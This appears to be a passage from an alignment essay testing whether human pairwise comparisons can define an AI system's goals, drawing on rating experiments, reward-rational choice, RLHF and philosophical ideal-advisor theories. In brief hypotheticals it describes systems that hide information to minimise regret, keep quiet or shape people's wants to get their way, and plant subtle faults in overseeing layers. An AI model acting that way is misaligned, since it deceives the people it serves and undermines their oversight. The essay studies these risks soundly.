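The second premise also supports human judgement in general, not comparisons in particular. Someone can judge whether an opinion was biased or, when testing a moral principle, whether an action would break a promise, without judging which of two outcomes is better. The case for preferring comparisons to other judgements therefore depends on the third premise.

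### What a comparison requires of a person

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano imagines rating an AI system's actions on a scale from 0 to 1 and finds it very hard, because a good score depends on what else the system could have done. It is also difficult to make scores both sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent from one judgement to the next. A comparison gives the rater a specific alternative to judge against. When Christiano and colleagues later trained simulated robots, they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

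*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 people each. Participants either estimated a number for each item or chose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons. People who compared directly made fewer errors in all seven experiments. Their error rate was 17% for distances between cities, compared with 46% for the converted estimates, and 6% for areas of circles, compared with 18%. This suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. Participants who compared also finished sooner, partly because each answer covered two items.

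The advantage was smallest for advertising taglines, which have no right answer. For these, the researchers measured how often people disagreed with one another, and the rates were 29% for comparisons and 31% for converted scores. Judging the value of a park is more like judging a tagline than estimating a distance, so the distance results may exaggerate how much comparisons would help the town. A comparison also conveys less information than an accurate score out of 100, so comparing is better only when it reduces errors enough to make up for this.

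*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analyses six experiments of this kind. The evidence that the two methods give different answers is strongest for the more subjective tasks, including taglines. The choice of method may therefore matter most on tasks where nobody can check which method gives the right answer.

Comparing outcomes doesn't require skill at producing them either. The resident can prefer a clinic without knowing how to build one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very slow to find, such as planning a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it.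 If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they couldn't do themselves.

Leike and colleagues allow for exceptions. Judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, although an explanation may make it easier. People also need help to judge machine code, a folded protein or the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues suggest training other AI systems to help, for example by summarising the plot of a novel for someone judging whether it is good. But if these assistants overlook some aspect of the outcome, the system they help to train may change that aspect in ways nobody wants.

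Whole futures are particularly hard to compare. In the robot experiments, people usually took three to five seconds to compare short clips, and for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. At that rate, comparing two forty-year futures would take at least eighty years. People would have to compare summaries instead, and whoever wrote the summaries would decide what to leave out. People might also judge futures badly, even if judging a future is easier than planning one.

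Finally, the resident can compare a clinic with a park without a theory of what makes either good. Writing down criteria requires at least part of such a theory, and some experts may be better at recognising good work than at describing it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They prompted a language model to write answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers judged the answers both by comparing pairs and by scoring each one against a rubric, a list of criteria legal experts had written for the task.

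Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparing also took less than half the time. Individual comparisons were still unreliable, matching the intended order about 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores. The result also depends on how the researchers defined the three levels. Yang and colleagues point out that each method of judging is itself a definition of quality, so they had no neutral standard to test the two against. Rubrics also have the advantage of showing why an answer got its score.

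The third premise is true only of methods that ask people to express a judgement. If a town instead watches the resident look for a parking space, it requires nothing from the resident.

### Whether comparisons are enough

The fourth premise depends on what people compare. Suppose the town is also choosing a colour for its bus shelters. The resident prefers the clinic to the park and green shelters to blue ones. One plan offers the clinic with blue shelters, and another offers the park with green shelters. The resident's two answers don't show which plan is better, because they don't include how much each preference matters.

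Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that the same problem affects chatbot training, where correcting a dangerous medical error and improving the style of a reply each count as one win. They prove that a training method that learns only which reply is better for each prompt can't always find the best available version of the chatbot. The Bradley–Terry model helps little, because people may reject a misspelt reply almost as reliably as a dangerous one. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each reply.

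Whitfill and Slocum suggest also asking how much people would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected such answers for more than 25,000 pairs of replies, and respondents reported that each answer took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the test favoured the first model because it was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict.

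The theorem doesn't rule out comparisons between complete outcomes. The town could ask the resident to compare the two plans directly, and a developer could ask people to compare whole chatbots or gambles between replies. The fourth premise can therefore be true of the proposal but false of the data developers usually collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a deeper objection, that some values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. If so, no set of questions would produce a utility function that represented them properly.

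Armstrong has doubts about people's answers, but he also builds on simple comparisons. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, his proposal starts from statements that A is better than B, each linked to the mental model the person was using at the time, and then combines these statements into a utility function.

### Three meanings of "simple"

People could call the oracle assumption simple because it is short to state, has few premises or requires little of the person. These kinds of simplicity can conflict. For example, watching someone requires less of them than asking questions, but designers may then need a long list of biases to interpret the person's behavior.

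The assumptions "people's comparisons are correct", "people's actions are optimal", and "people always choose the worst option" are similarly short, so a designer can't use brevity to choose among them.

A short assumption can be enough to identify very complicated preferences. A full description of the resident's preferences might fill a library, but the rule "believe the resident's answers" is one sentence, because the answers supply the detail. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers a more ambitious version. Designers might label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the system might then understand these ideas well enough to learn from psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written.

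Armstrong also says this could fail if people's preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The system would then treat a psychology paper as one more piece of human behaviour to predict, without learning from it which behaviour is biased. He gives the example of Herodotus's remark that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. This is a comparison, but a sensible reader would want to know who Herodotus was, what he had experienced and whether he really said it. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't solve this if the examples didn't make clear what the designers meant by a preference. A direct answer from the resident avoids some of these difficulties, because the town knows who is answering and what it asked.

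Comparisons require fewer assumptions than ratings. If every rating is accurate, so is every comparison derived from the ratings. The reverse isn't true, because someone might rank the four uses correctly and still have no consistent idea of what 70 out of 100 means. A designer who trusts ratings therefore has to assume everything that comparisons require, as well as a reliable scale. No equally neat argument favors comparisons over the other alternatives, which rest on different premises.

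### Where the alternatives fail

The table compares the oracle assumption with five others. All six also assume that what the person wants is the right standard.

| Assumption | What else must be true | Where it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons are correct | The person is sincere, understands both outcomes and gives consistent, stable answers | Outcomes the person doesn't understand |
| Actions are optimal | The person knows what each available action would do and always takes the best one | Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a ballot paper |
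| Actions are noisily optimal | Mistakes are random, and serious ones are rarer | Habits that repeat the same mistake |
| Expressed regret is accurate | People regret only what was worse for them, and say so | Politeness, and people who regret everything |
| Numerical ratings are accurate | Everything that comparisons require, and a scale that never shifts | Raters who are stricter on some days than on others |
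| Written principles are correct | Somebody can state in advance what makes an outcome good and how much each factor matters | Cases the author didn't foresee |

Allowing for random mistakes makes the assumption about actions more realistic, but not realistic enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* notes that people make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things or giving too much weight to the present. If someone puts off saving for retirement every month, a system that expects only random mistakes will conclude that they don't want to save.

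Regret can help identify such mistakes, but *Normative assumptions* warns that relying on it alone might produce a system that simply minimises regret, which it could do by hiding from people what they had missed. A comment under the same essay describes a hypothetical person who regrets every choice, so their regret would reveal nothing about what they wanted.

In everyday life, these assumptions often lead to similar conclusions. Someone who likes tea tends to buy it, say that they like it and regret running out. According to *Why we need a theory of human values*, what people do, say and regret may support different conclusions about their values in extreme situations. Some of those situations would be welcome, such as a world without absolute poverty. The choice of assumption would matter most in extreme situations, but the oracle assumption is also weakest there, because people are least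 likely to understand the outcomes they are comparing when the situation is unfamiliar.

### Reward-rational choice

Designers don't have to rely on only one kind of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a model that covers comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and even the use of an off switch. It treats each of these as a choice that is approximately rational, given what the person wants. To interpret the choice, a designer has to specify two things:

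- The choice set C contains the options the person could have chosen.
- The grounding function ψ links each option to what the robot would do as a result.

If r is the person's reward function, the probability that they choose option c is

P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / (sum of e^(β·r(ψ(d))) over every option d in C)

The number β represents how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option in the set approaches 1.

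For a comparison, C contains the two outcomes in the question, and ψ leaves them unchanged. With β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. As β approaches infinity, it describes a perfect oracle, except when the two outcomes are tied.

An off switch needs more interpretation, because the model has to treat pressing it as a comparison between two outcomes. Suppose a robot is felling the trees on the plot, and the resident presses stop when half of them are down. Pressing the button leaves half the trees standing, and doing nothing would have left none, so the robot can infer that the resident probably prefers half the trees to none. If half the trees are worth 2 more than none, the resident will press the button 88% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2.

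Rewarding or punishing a robot may also involve a comparison. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected. They therefore model punishment as choosing the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour the person saw.

Another reason to start with comparisons is that the question includes both outcomes, so the designer doesn't have to guess which options the person had. Most other behaviour requires that guess, since a resident, for example, may drive only because there is no bus.

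But comparisons aren't always the most informative evidence. A demonstration can show that one course of action is better than many others, whereas a comparison covers only two. In experiments where a robot could choose which kind of evidence to request, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining what it had learned. A designer can therefore treat comparisons as the basic assumption and still collect demonstrations first.

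Combining kinds of evidence may also help to reveal biases. A comment under Armstrong's essay points out that people often approve of things they don't do. If the same preferences produce both their approval and their behavior, some of the differences between the two must come from bias, though deciding which ones would still require a further assumption.

The model does badly when people's mistakes aren't random. Milli gives the example of temptation, where someone wants to eat salad but orders cake whenever cake is on the menu. A system that treats these orders as rational will conclude that the person wants cake, and Milli shows that it can't recover what the person wanted before the temptation arose from the orders alone. Comparisons can reveal this preference if the designer asks people to compare menus in advance and they foresee their own temptation. The person would rather have a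 menu with only salad than one with both, which would make little sense if they wanted cake. For n items, the number of menu comparisons needed grows slightly faster than n², although far fewer are enough for an approximate answer.

### What developers train on now

Comparisons remain a standard source of training data for chatbots, though developers now use several others too. In Yang and colleagues' account, comparisons and rubrics are the two main kinds of feedback for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Developers can use comparisons to train a separate reward model, as in RLHF, or train the chatbot on them directly, as in direct preference optimisation. In a variant, AI systems rather than people supply the feedback. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the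 AI's judgements.

For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards. A program compares the chatbot's answer with a known solution or runs its code against a set of tests. The same survey cites DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math as evidence that this method can produce strong reasoning models, and says that such rewards are cheaper and less subjective than rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are difficult to use without a clear ground truth. They also leave some questions about value open, because a developer may want to reward an answer's style or length as well as its correctness, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

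Rubrics extend automatic scoring to more open-ended tasks. A language model checks a reply against each criterion and combines the results into a single score. In some systems, the criteria depend on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one component to write a rubric and another to use it to predict which of two replies is better. Both components receive a reward when the prediction matches a recorded preference, so the comparisons are the ground truth for the rubric.

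These papers describe methods across the field, and individual companies may combine them in different proportions. Developers tend to move away from comparisons when they can check answers automatically. That is a good reason to depart from the baseline, though lower cost would also explain the move. For other tasks, the evidence is mixed. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, but Yang and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models.

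## Whether an answer defines what is better or reports it

Developers who train a system on comparisons, ratings or written criteria let somebody's judgement decide what the system should aim for. The authority premise is that they are right to do so. It could be true for two different reasons, which Plato separated in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. Similarly, the resident may call the clinic better because it is better, or the clinic may be better because the resident says so.

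The resident's answer is a definition if saying that the clinic is better makes it so. The resident then can't be wrong, just as parents can't be wrong about the name they give a child. The answer is a report if the resident gives it because the clinic is better. It is then evidence of a fact that could have been otherwise, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. A third view, called revision below, is that the answer is evidence but nobody knows in advance exactly how to read it, so later answers can change how earlier ones should be read.

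Even perfect answers would not show whether they define what is better or report it, because a resident who tracked the truth perfectly would give the same six answers as a resident whose answers created it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains that subjective theories of well-being claim more than a perfect match between what people desire and what is good for them. They claim that the desires make those things good. The difference between creating the truth and tracking it matters only when an answer seems wrong.

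### One regret, three readings

Suppose the resident spends a long time looking for a parking space on Monday, then says a car park would be better than a clinic. On Thursday they learn that the nearest existing clinic is about to close, which would leave them and a sick neighbour an hour from a doctor. They regret Monday's answer and say the clinic would be better.

| Reading | Monday's answer | Thursday's regret | What the system should do |
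|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Correct, because the resident gave it | A change in what is better | Follow whichever answer the definition specifies, such as the latest |
| Report | Evidence, probably misleading | Evidence of a mistake on Monday | Estimate which use is better, giving informed answers more weight |
| Revision | Evidence of uncertain strength | Evidence about the plot and about how to read the resident | Update the estimate and its way of reading answers, and expect to change both again |

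Under the simplest definition, nobody made a mistake. The car park was better on Monday and the clinic is better on Thursday. If the system had known on Tuesday that the other clinic was closing, it would have had no reason to say so, because Monday's answer was already correct. It might even have had reason to keep quiet if a car park was easier to build. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its way by shaping what they want.

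If an answer reports what is better, the system has to weigh the two answers against each other. Suppose it treats the resident as right 70% of the time when they lack an important fact and 90% of the time when they have it. If the odds start even and the errors are independent, Monday's answer makes them 7 to 3 in favour of the car park. Thursday's answer then multiplies the odds for the clinic by 9, which makes them 27 to 7 in its favour, a probability of 79%. The system should also have told the resident about the closure as soon as it had that information, because an informed answer is better evidence.

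The figures of 70% and 90% can also change under revision. Suppose the resident says on Sunday that a frightening news story had upset them on Thursday, and that their answers in such a mood are no better than a coin toss. If the system fully believes this, it ignores Thursday's answer, and the probability that the clinic is better drops to 30%. If it gives Sunday's remark a 60% chance of being true, it should treat Thursday's answer as 66% reliable (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9). The probability that the clinic is better is then about 45%, and the system should probably ask again. Sunday's remark changed the estimate by more than 30 percentage points, even though it wasn't about clinics or car parks.

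### Choosing a definition

Armstrong defends a version of the definition reading in *Learning values, or defining them?* by comparing two questions. The first is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. This has a definite answer, almost certainly "no", even if nobody ever checks. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone already knows all the relevant facts, including that Argentina officially won, so people who still dispute the victory disagree about what should count as winning.

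Researchers in value learning usually suppose that people have a true reward function R and offer a procedure P for finding it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have instead defined human values, since they specify how to calculate them but never show that a separate R exists. Talking about R is simpler but misleading. Researchers who believe in R are slower to suspect that P will go wrong, and when it does, they try to make it "more rational" instead of asking whether it is a good definition of human values. Armstrong would advise them to ask this even if R exists, because nobody has defined R satisfactorily, and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

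One procedure would ask the resident once, on a Monday, and treat the answer as final. Designers can reject this procedure without appealing to a hidden fact about car parks. They only have to see that it ignores the resident's regret on Thursday and decide whether that is acceptable for the town's purposes. This is a healthy way for designers to think, but it also means that the resident has authority over the plot only because the designers chose a definition that grants it.

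The usual objection to the simplest definition is that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if they tried it. If people's current desires determined what is good for them, the marriage would be good for the woman and the pineapple would not be good for the other person, which hardly anyone believes.

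### What a better-informed self would say

Philosophers who want to keep the view that an answer defines what is better usually respond by changing whose answer counts. Sobel traces this idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's pairwise test, x is better for a person than y if the person would prefer x while fully acquainted with both, leaving moral considerations aside. In 1952 Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to morality, explaining what is right by the reactions of an imagined observer who is impartial and knows all the facts.

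In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's own good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of the person would want the actual person to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for itself. A resident who knew everything would have no use for a library card, but might still advise the actual resident to get one. Such theories are called ideal advisor theories. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states a general form, in which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation.

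An informed resident would have chosen the clinic on Monday, so on these theories the clinic was better all along and the actual answer was a mistake. Treating the answer as a report leads to the same conclusion, but these theories require no fact beyond what the resident would say if informed.

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who holds a definition view can justify this repair. People change the battery in a watch to make it better at showing the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to change the battery. Enoch argues that there is likewise no reason to improve the resident's answers unless they are supposed to match something independent of them.

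Sobel replies with the example of a test to find someone's favourite flavour of ice cream. The organisers might have the person cleanse their palate between samples, vary the order, and check that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They want the person to respond to what the ice cream is really like, and they can take these precautions without having a correct flavour in mind. The resident's answer on Monday had a similar problem to the sample spoiled by toothpaste, because the resident was responding to an imaginary town in which the other clinic stayed open.

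This reply justifies informing the resident, but imagining a resident who is also calmer, kinder or more public-spirited would take a separate argument. Enoch also accepts that the objection has little force against philosophers who offer idealised desires as a replacement for a confused everyday notion of value. AI designers are in much the same position, since they have to choose a target for a machine and needn't claim that their definition captures what people have always meant by "good".

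In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a target, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Williamson, Yudkowsky explains that the aim was a description a computer could at least approximate. Telling a chess program to "make good moves" is useless, whereas a precise test for a winning position gives the programmer something to work with. For a person who is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water, the method would work like this:

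1. The system builds an accurate model of how the person makes decisions. The model predicts that they will drink the bleach.
2. It separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe.
3. It replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. The model now chooses water.

The second step is the difficult one because it needs a normative assumption, since behaviour alone doesn't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of a person to be very messy, and doubts that giving it more knowledge and running it for longer would be enough to produce coherent advice.

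Sobel defends idealisation against Enoch, but he had earlier raised a serious problem for it in a 1994 paper that *Against Utilitarianism* discusses. There seems to be no single informed standpoint from which someone could compare all the lives a person might lead. Suppose the advisor has to choose between life as a concert pianist and life on a small island whose people have never heard of anywhere else. Not knowing about any other life is part of what living on the island is like. An advisor who has already lived as a pianist can't experience the island that way unless they first forget the pianist's life, and then they have nothing to compare the island with.

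Yudkowsky answers that living a life doesn't always make someone a better judge of it. A version of Yudkowsky addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and Yudkowsky doesn't want that opinion to count. The advisor should judge predicted experiences by the person's present values, which can include a wish to develop new tastes. This handles the heroin case well, but Yudkowsky concedes that it mostly replaces the original difficulty with that of building an advisor that cares about a future self without adopting all of that self's desires.

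Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating several versions of the person, each developed along a different path, and having them vote and bargain. A commenter points out that a vote among different people doesn't solve the problem of comparing their well-being, and asks why a vote among versions of one person would. The designers would also have to decide which versions get a vote. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell people what to value unless people choose to let them. If one informed version of the resident prefers the clinic and another the park, the actual resident still has to decide which to follow.

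### What could show that a report is wrong

Someone who doubts a thermometer can check it against a more accurate one. If the resident's answers report what is better, rather than define it, there must be a similar way to check them, or the figures of 70% and 90% are guesses.

The obvious standards for checking an answer are all human judgements or depend on them. A person's answer on Thursday can correct the one they gave on Monday, but both come from the same person. The town could measure health or life expectancy, which are matters of fact, but somebody first has to judge that a longer life matters more than an easier drive to work. A powerful system might learn to predict what a careful committee would say without convening it. Bridgers replies that people would still have to give some answers themselves to show that the predictions were accurate.

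In practice, designers might take as ground truth whatever the resident says after reading the full plans, sleeping on it and talking to a doctor. If they check other answers only against that one, treating those answers as reports works much like defining the better outcome as whichever one the resident chooses after that careful procedure.

In practice, a system that treats the careful answer as a definition has nothing more to learn once it can predict that answer. If it instead treats the answer as a report, it should keep some doubt about even the best answer available, so it has a reason to reconsider if the resident objects later. That doubt is useful even if Armstrong is right that nothing like the teapot lies behind the answers, because it guards against a badly chosen definition.

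### Letting later answers change how the system reads earlier ones

The AI researcher Abram Demski tries to build this doubt into every part of a learning system. Demski calls the task learning normativity, where "normativity" means roughly what people convey with the word "should". The main example is how children learn correct English from people who make mistakes. No known set of rules and no collection of texts fully defines correct usage, but nearly everyone learns it and can correct some of their own errors. Demski hopes a machine could learn values in the same way, without treating any one source as final.

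*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains what such a system would need. Its main requirements are these:

- No perfect feedback. The system never treats an answer as beyond doubt, and people can say how sure they are.
- Reinterpretable feedback. The system can change its mind about what an answer meant.
- No perfect loss function. The formula that scores the system's performance is also open to correction.
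- Learning at every level. The system learns about values, about how to learn values, about how to learn that, and so on.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because more answers don't remove a bias like the one caused by the leaflet's photograph of a sunny park. If the resident later says the photograph swayed them, a system with reinterpretable feedback can change how it interprets every earlier answer. The third requirement addresses a mistake by the designers, who mean that good outcomes lie roughly in a certain direction but write a formula that specifies the direction exactly. The system then optimises whatever the formula specifies.

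A second component, an overseer, could learn which of the first component's habits people dislike. The town's overseer might learn to discount answers that the resident gives straight after looking for a parking space. But the overseer may pick up bad habits of its own, which nobody can correct in this design, and a third component would have the same problem. Demski therefore wants feedback to apply to the whole process. Because people can comment directly on only a few levels, lessons from one level should carry over to others. If the resident explains that tired people judge badly, the lesson applies to tired people's opinions about parks and to their opinions about which of their own opinions to trust.

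Demski's first design uses quantilizers, systems that choose at random from, say, the best 10% of a set of options that people consider fairly safe, instead of always taking the option with the highest score. Each quantilizer can propose a new set of safe quantilizers and a new way of scoring them. Layers of quantilizers judge one another until adding another layer makes no difference. Demski says the design fails in two important ways. Once people's feedback has entered the system, it can't be reinterpreted. And a harmful quantilizer in the first layer could plant subtle faults in later layers and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to correct.

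The first layer illustrates the more general worry that the regress has to stop somewhere. Many different arrangements of quantilizers are stable, including some crazy ones, and the starting point determines which of them the system reaches. Designers must also decide what counts as feedback before the system can learn to reinterpret any. Demski accepts that nobody can avoid all assumptions and wants to avoid only those that are stronger than the designers intended. Shah adds that people may be worse at judging methods of judgement than at judging ordinary cases, because they overlook considerations that a concrete example would make obvious. A system that understands reasonably well how to be helpful, or how to accept correction, might be good enough without learning at every level.

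In a survey looking for ways to learn values without a ground truth, Joel Saarinen compares three designs and considers Demski's the most promising. Saarinen doubts that a ground truth exists because small changes of context can change which value a person should act on. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. This is weak evidence by itself, since a full description of the outcome would include whose party it was, and the ground truth might exist but be complicated.

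Changes in values are better evidence. Suppose the resident learned nothing between Monday and Thursday but stopped caring about driving. Neither answer is better informed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose theory Saarinen also reviews, would assign weights to the past, present and future selves and combine their utilities. If Monday's self values the car park at 10 and the clinic at 4, and Thursday's self values them at 2 and 9, equal weights give the car park 6 and the clinic 6.5. The clinic scores higher whenever Thursday's self has more than about 46% of the weight.

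Pettigrew gives more weight to past selves who made sacrifices and to future selves who share more of the person's present outlook, but offers no exact rule. The calculation also assumes that both selves measure utility on the same scale. Saarinen mainly objects that the method doesn't exclude bad values, so a person who expects to become cruel would have to take the cruel self's wishes into account.

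The survey's other candidate, by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, treats a decision between people as a convention. Two people who can't compare their utilities directly keep adjusting their estimates of how much each has at stake until they agree. Saarinen points out that they might agree to do something wrong, such as robbing a bank.

### Whether human standards are enough

The AI researcher Charlie Steiner, in an online exchange with Shah, suggests doing without true values. Steiner thinks people have no true utility function for a system to find, but they have some idea of what moral reasoning better than their own would look like. It would be careful and considerate of others, would lead to outcomes that ordinary people consider fairly good, and would not depend on the quirks people regard as biases. A system could try to meet those standards.

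Shah largely agrees but thinks the plan still contains an assumption. If human standards give each reasoner a score, then which reasoner scores highest is a fact about the world, and a system could in principle discover it. But that fact doesn't imply that anyone ought to do what the highest-scoring reasoner recommends. Somebody has to add that premise to get from what is the case to what ought to be. Shah doesn't consider this a reason for despair. Deducing that the sun will rise tomorrow also requires assuming that the future will resemble the past, and people are content to assume it.

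Steiner replies that the comparison isn't perfect, and doubts that a more polished version of the assumption would mention "ought facts". Designers could build the highest-scoring reasoner without believing in such facts. But a weaker form of Shah's point still holds, because they would have decided to let human standards guide a powerful machine, and they couldn't have settled that by observation.

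The authority premise is the same kind of bridge, with the resident's answers in place of f. Steiner's standards are broader, so one bad day is less likely to distort them. They are also vaguer, and a system that searched for the highest score might find a reasoner that was unusually good at impressing people.

### Whether preferences are the right standard

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different objection to the premise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences should not be the authority on what is better, because people construct them from values and reasons. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or beauty, weighs those standards against one another as far as possible, and then decides, but a comparison records only the decision.

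Two residents might both prefer the clinic to the park. One wants medical care for older neighbours, and the other is afraid that a park would be noisy at night. If the town adds a day centre for older people to the list, the first resident will probably like it, and the second may not care. Their identical answers don't predict this difference. Further comparisons could distinguish the two residents, but only if somebody thought of the right ones. The town could instead ask each of them why they prefer the clinic.

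Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the workers who train chatbots usually judge how well a reply follows instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than which outcome is better. They call these goodness-of-a-kind judgements. One letter may be a better forgery than another even though the world would be better without either, so a system that learned only from such judgements would learn what makes a forgery good but not whether to write one.

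Several recent papers make related criticisms. According to IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, most widely deployed systems are built on the assumption that behaviour that matches people's preferences also matches their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that developers use preferences in place of values, whether they train a reward model, train on comparisons directly or use feedback from another AI system. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike.

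Defenders of the oracle proposal can accept much of this, because the proposal asks about complete outcomes. The resident's answer can therefore reflect all their values and take account of any promise the town would break. Reasons can also mislead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge psychological theories on which the reasons people give don't usually cause their actions, though those reasons can still justify them.

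Summaries of reasons can lose information too. The similarly titled *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for collecting people's justifications for their preferences and instructing a language model to combine them into general principles, leaving out contextual details. But a detail such as "because the other clinic is closing" may be the whole reason for the resident's answer.

A stronger criticism is that some preferences don't deserve authority even when they are informed and sincere. *Position* (2026) argues against aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences, on the grounds that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think that humanity's moral record makes alignment with human preferences about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, but they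 add that the alternative isn't obvious.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards that suit a system's role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which means admitting uncertainty about what the person wants, leaving hard choices to them, letting their values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to help them harm others. On Tuesday, such an assistant would have told the resident about the closure even if the resident had not asked. This is clearly better than following Monday's answer exactly.

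The proposal changes the question people answer without removing their authority. Developers would train such an assistant using human judgements about what good assistance looks like, and under the proposal, everyone affected would help set the standards. Those judgements may be mistaken in the same ways as judgements about car parks. But people probably have more experience of good and bad helpers than of whole futures, which may make the new question easier. The assistant would still have to find out what the resident wants, and it could do this by asking for comparisons.

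### Better for the resident or better overall

When asked whether the clinic is better than the car park, the resident may take "better" to mean better for them, or better all things considered, including the effects on other people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern a person's own well-being, from all-things-considered preferences, and both from elicited preferences, which are whatever a training method happens to collect. It gives the example of asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but that would not show whether they think anyone should build it.

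Thursday's regret is ambiguous in the same way. The resident may dread an hour's journey to the doctor, or may be thinking of the sick neighbour. In the second case, Monday's answer might still be true of the resident's own interests. If so, a system that recorded "the clinic is better for the resident" would be wrong, and might later make a bad choice on a matter that affects only the resident.

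The ambiguity can also change the result when several people answer. Suppose two healthy drivers would each gain 1 unit of well-being from a car park, and a sick neighbour would gain 3 from a clinic, all on a common scale. The car park wins by two votes to one if each person says which would be better for them, but the clinic wins unanimously if each says which would produce more well-being in total. If one driver answers about the town and the other about themselves, the clinic wins by two votes to one.

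Asking people only about themselves avoids some of this, but it is hard to separate preferences about oneself from preferences about others. A parent's concern for a child, for example, is part of the parent's own happiness. Sobel notes that philosophers have had trouble saying which of a person's informed desires bear on their own good, and that a theory which counted all of them would leave no room for self-sacrifice. Such a theory would imply that a resident who knowingly gives up a parking space for the neighbour's sake has made no sacrifice.

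Which reading of the answers makes sense also depends on the question. The definition reading suits "better for me" fairly well, at least with an informed resident, because two residents can define different things as good for themselves without contradiction. It doesn't suit "better overall", because if one resident says that the clinic would be better overall and another says that the park would, both answers can't define what is better. At least one must be a mistaken report, unless "overall" just means better overall by that person's own standards. A town that wants to give its residents the last word should therefore ask what would be better for them, and treat their opinions about what would be better for everyone as evidence.

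## What a person must know to compare two outcomes

A resident can be the final authority on what would be better for them and still choose badly, because they may not understand the options. The knowledge premise is that the person understands both outcomes. But nobody can observe an outcome before it happens. If the town gives the resident one leaflet about a clinic and another about a park, the resident has to imagine whatever the leaflets leave out.

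An answer therefore depends on beliefs as well as values. If the resident maximises expected utility, they choose A over B when

Σ P(s | description of A) × U(s) > Σ P(s | description of B) × U(s)

Each sum is over every way s that things could turn out. U(s) is how good s would be to the resident, and P is how likely the resident thinks s is after reading the description. The oracle assumption leaves out P, which is harmless only if the resident's probabilities are accurate.

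### A clinic that might close

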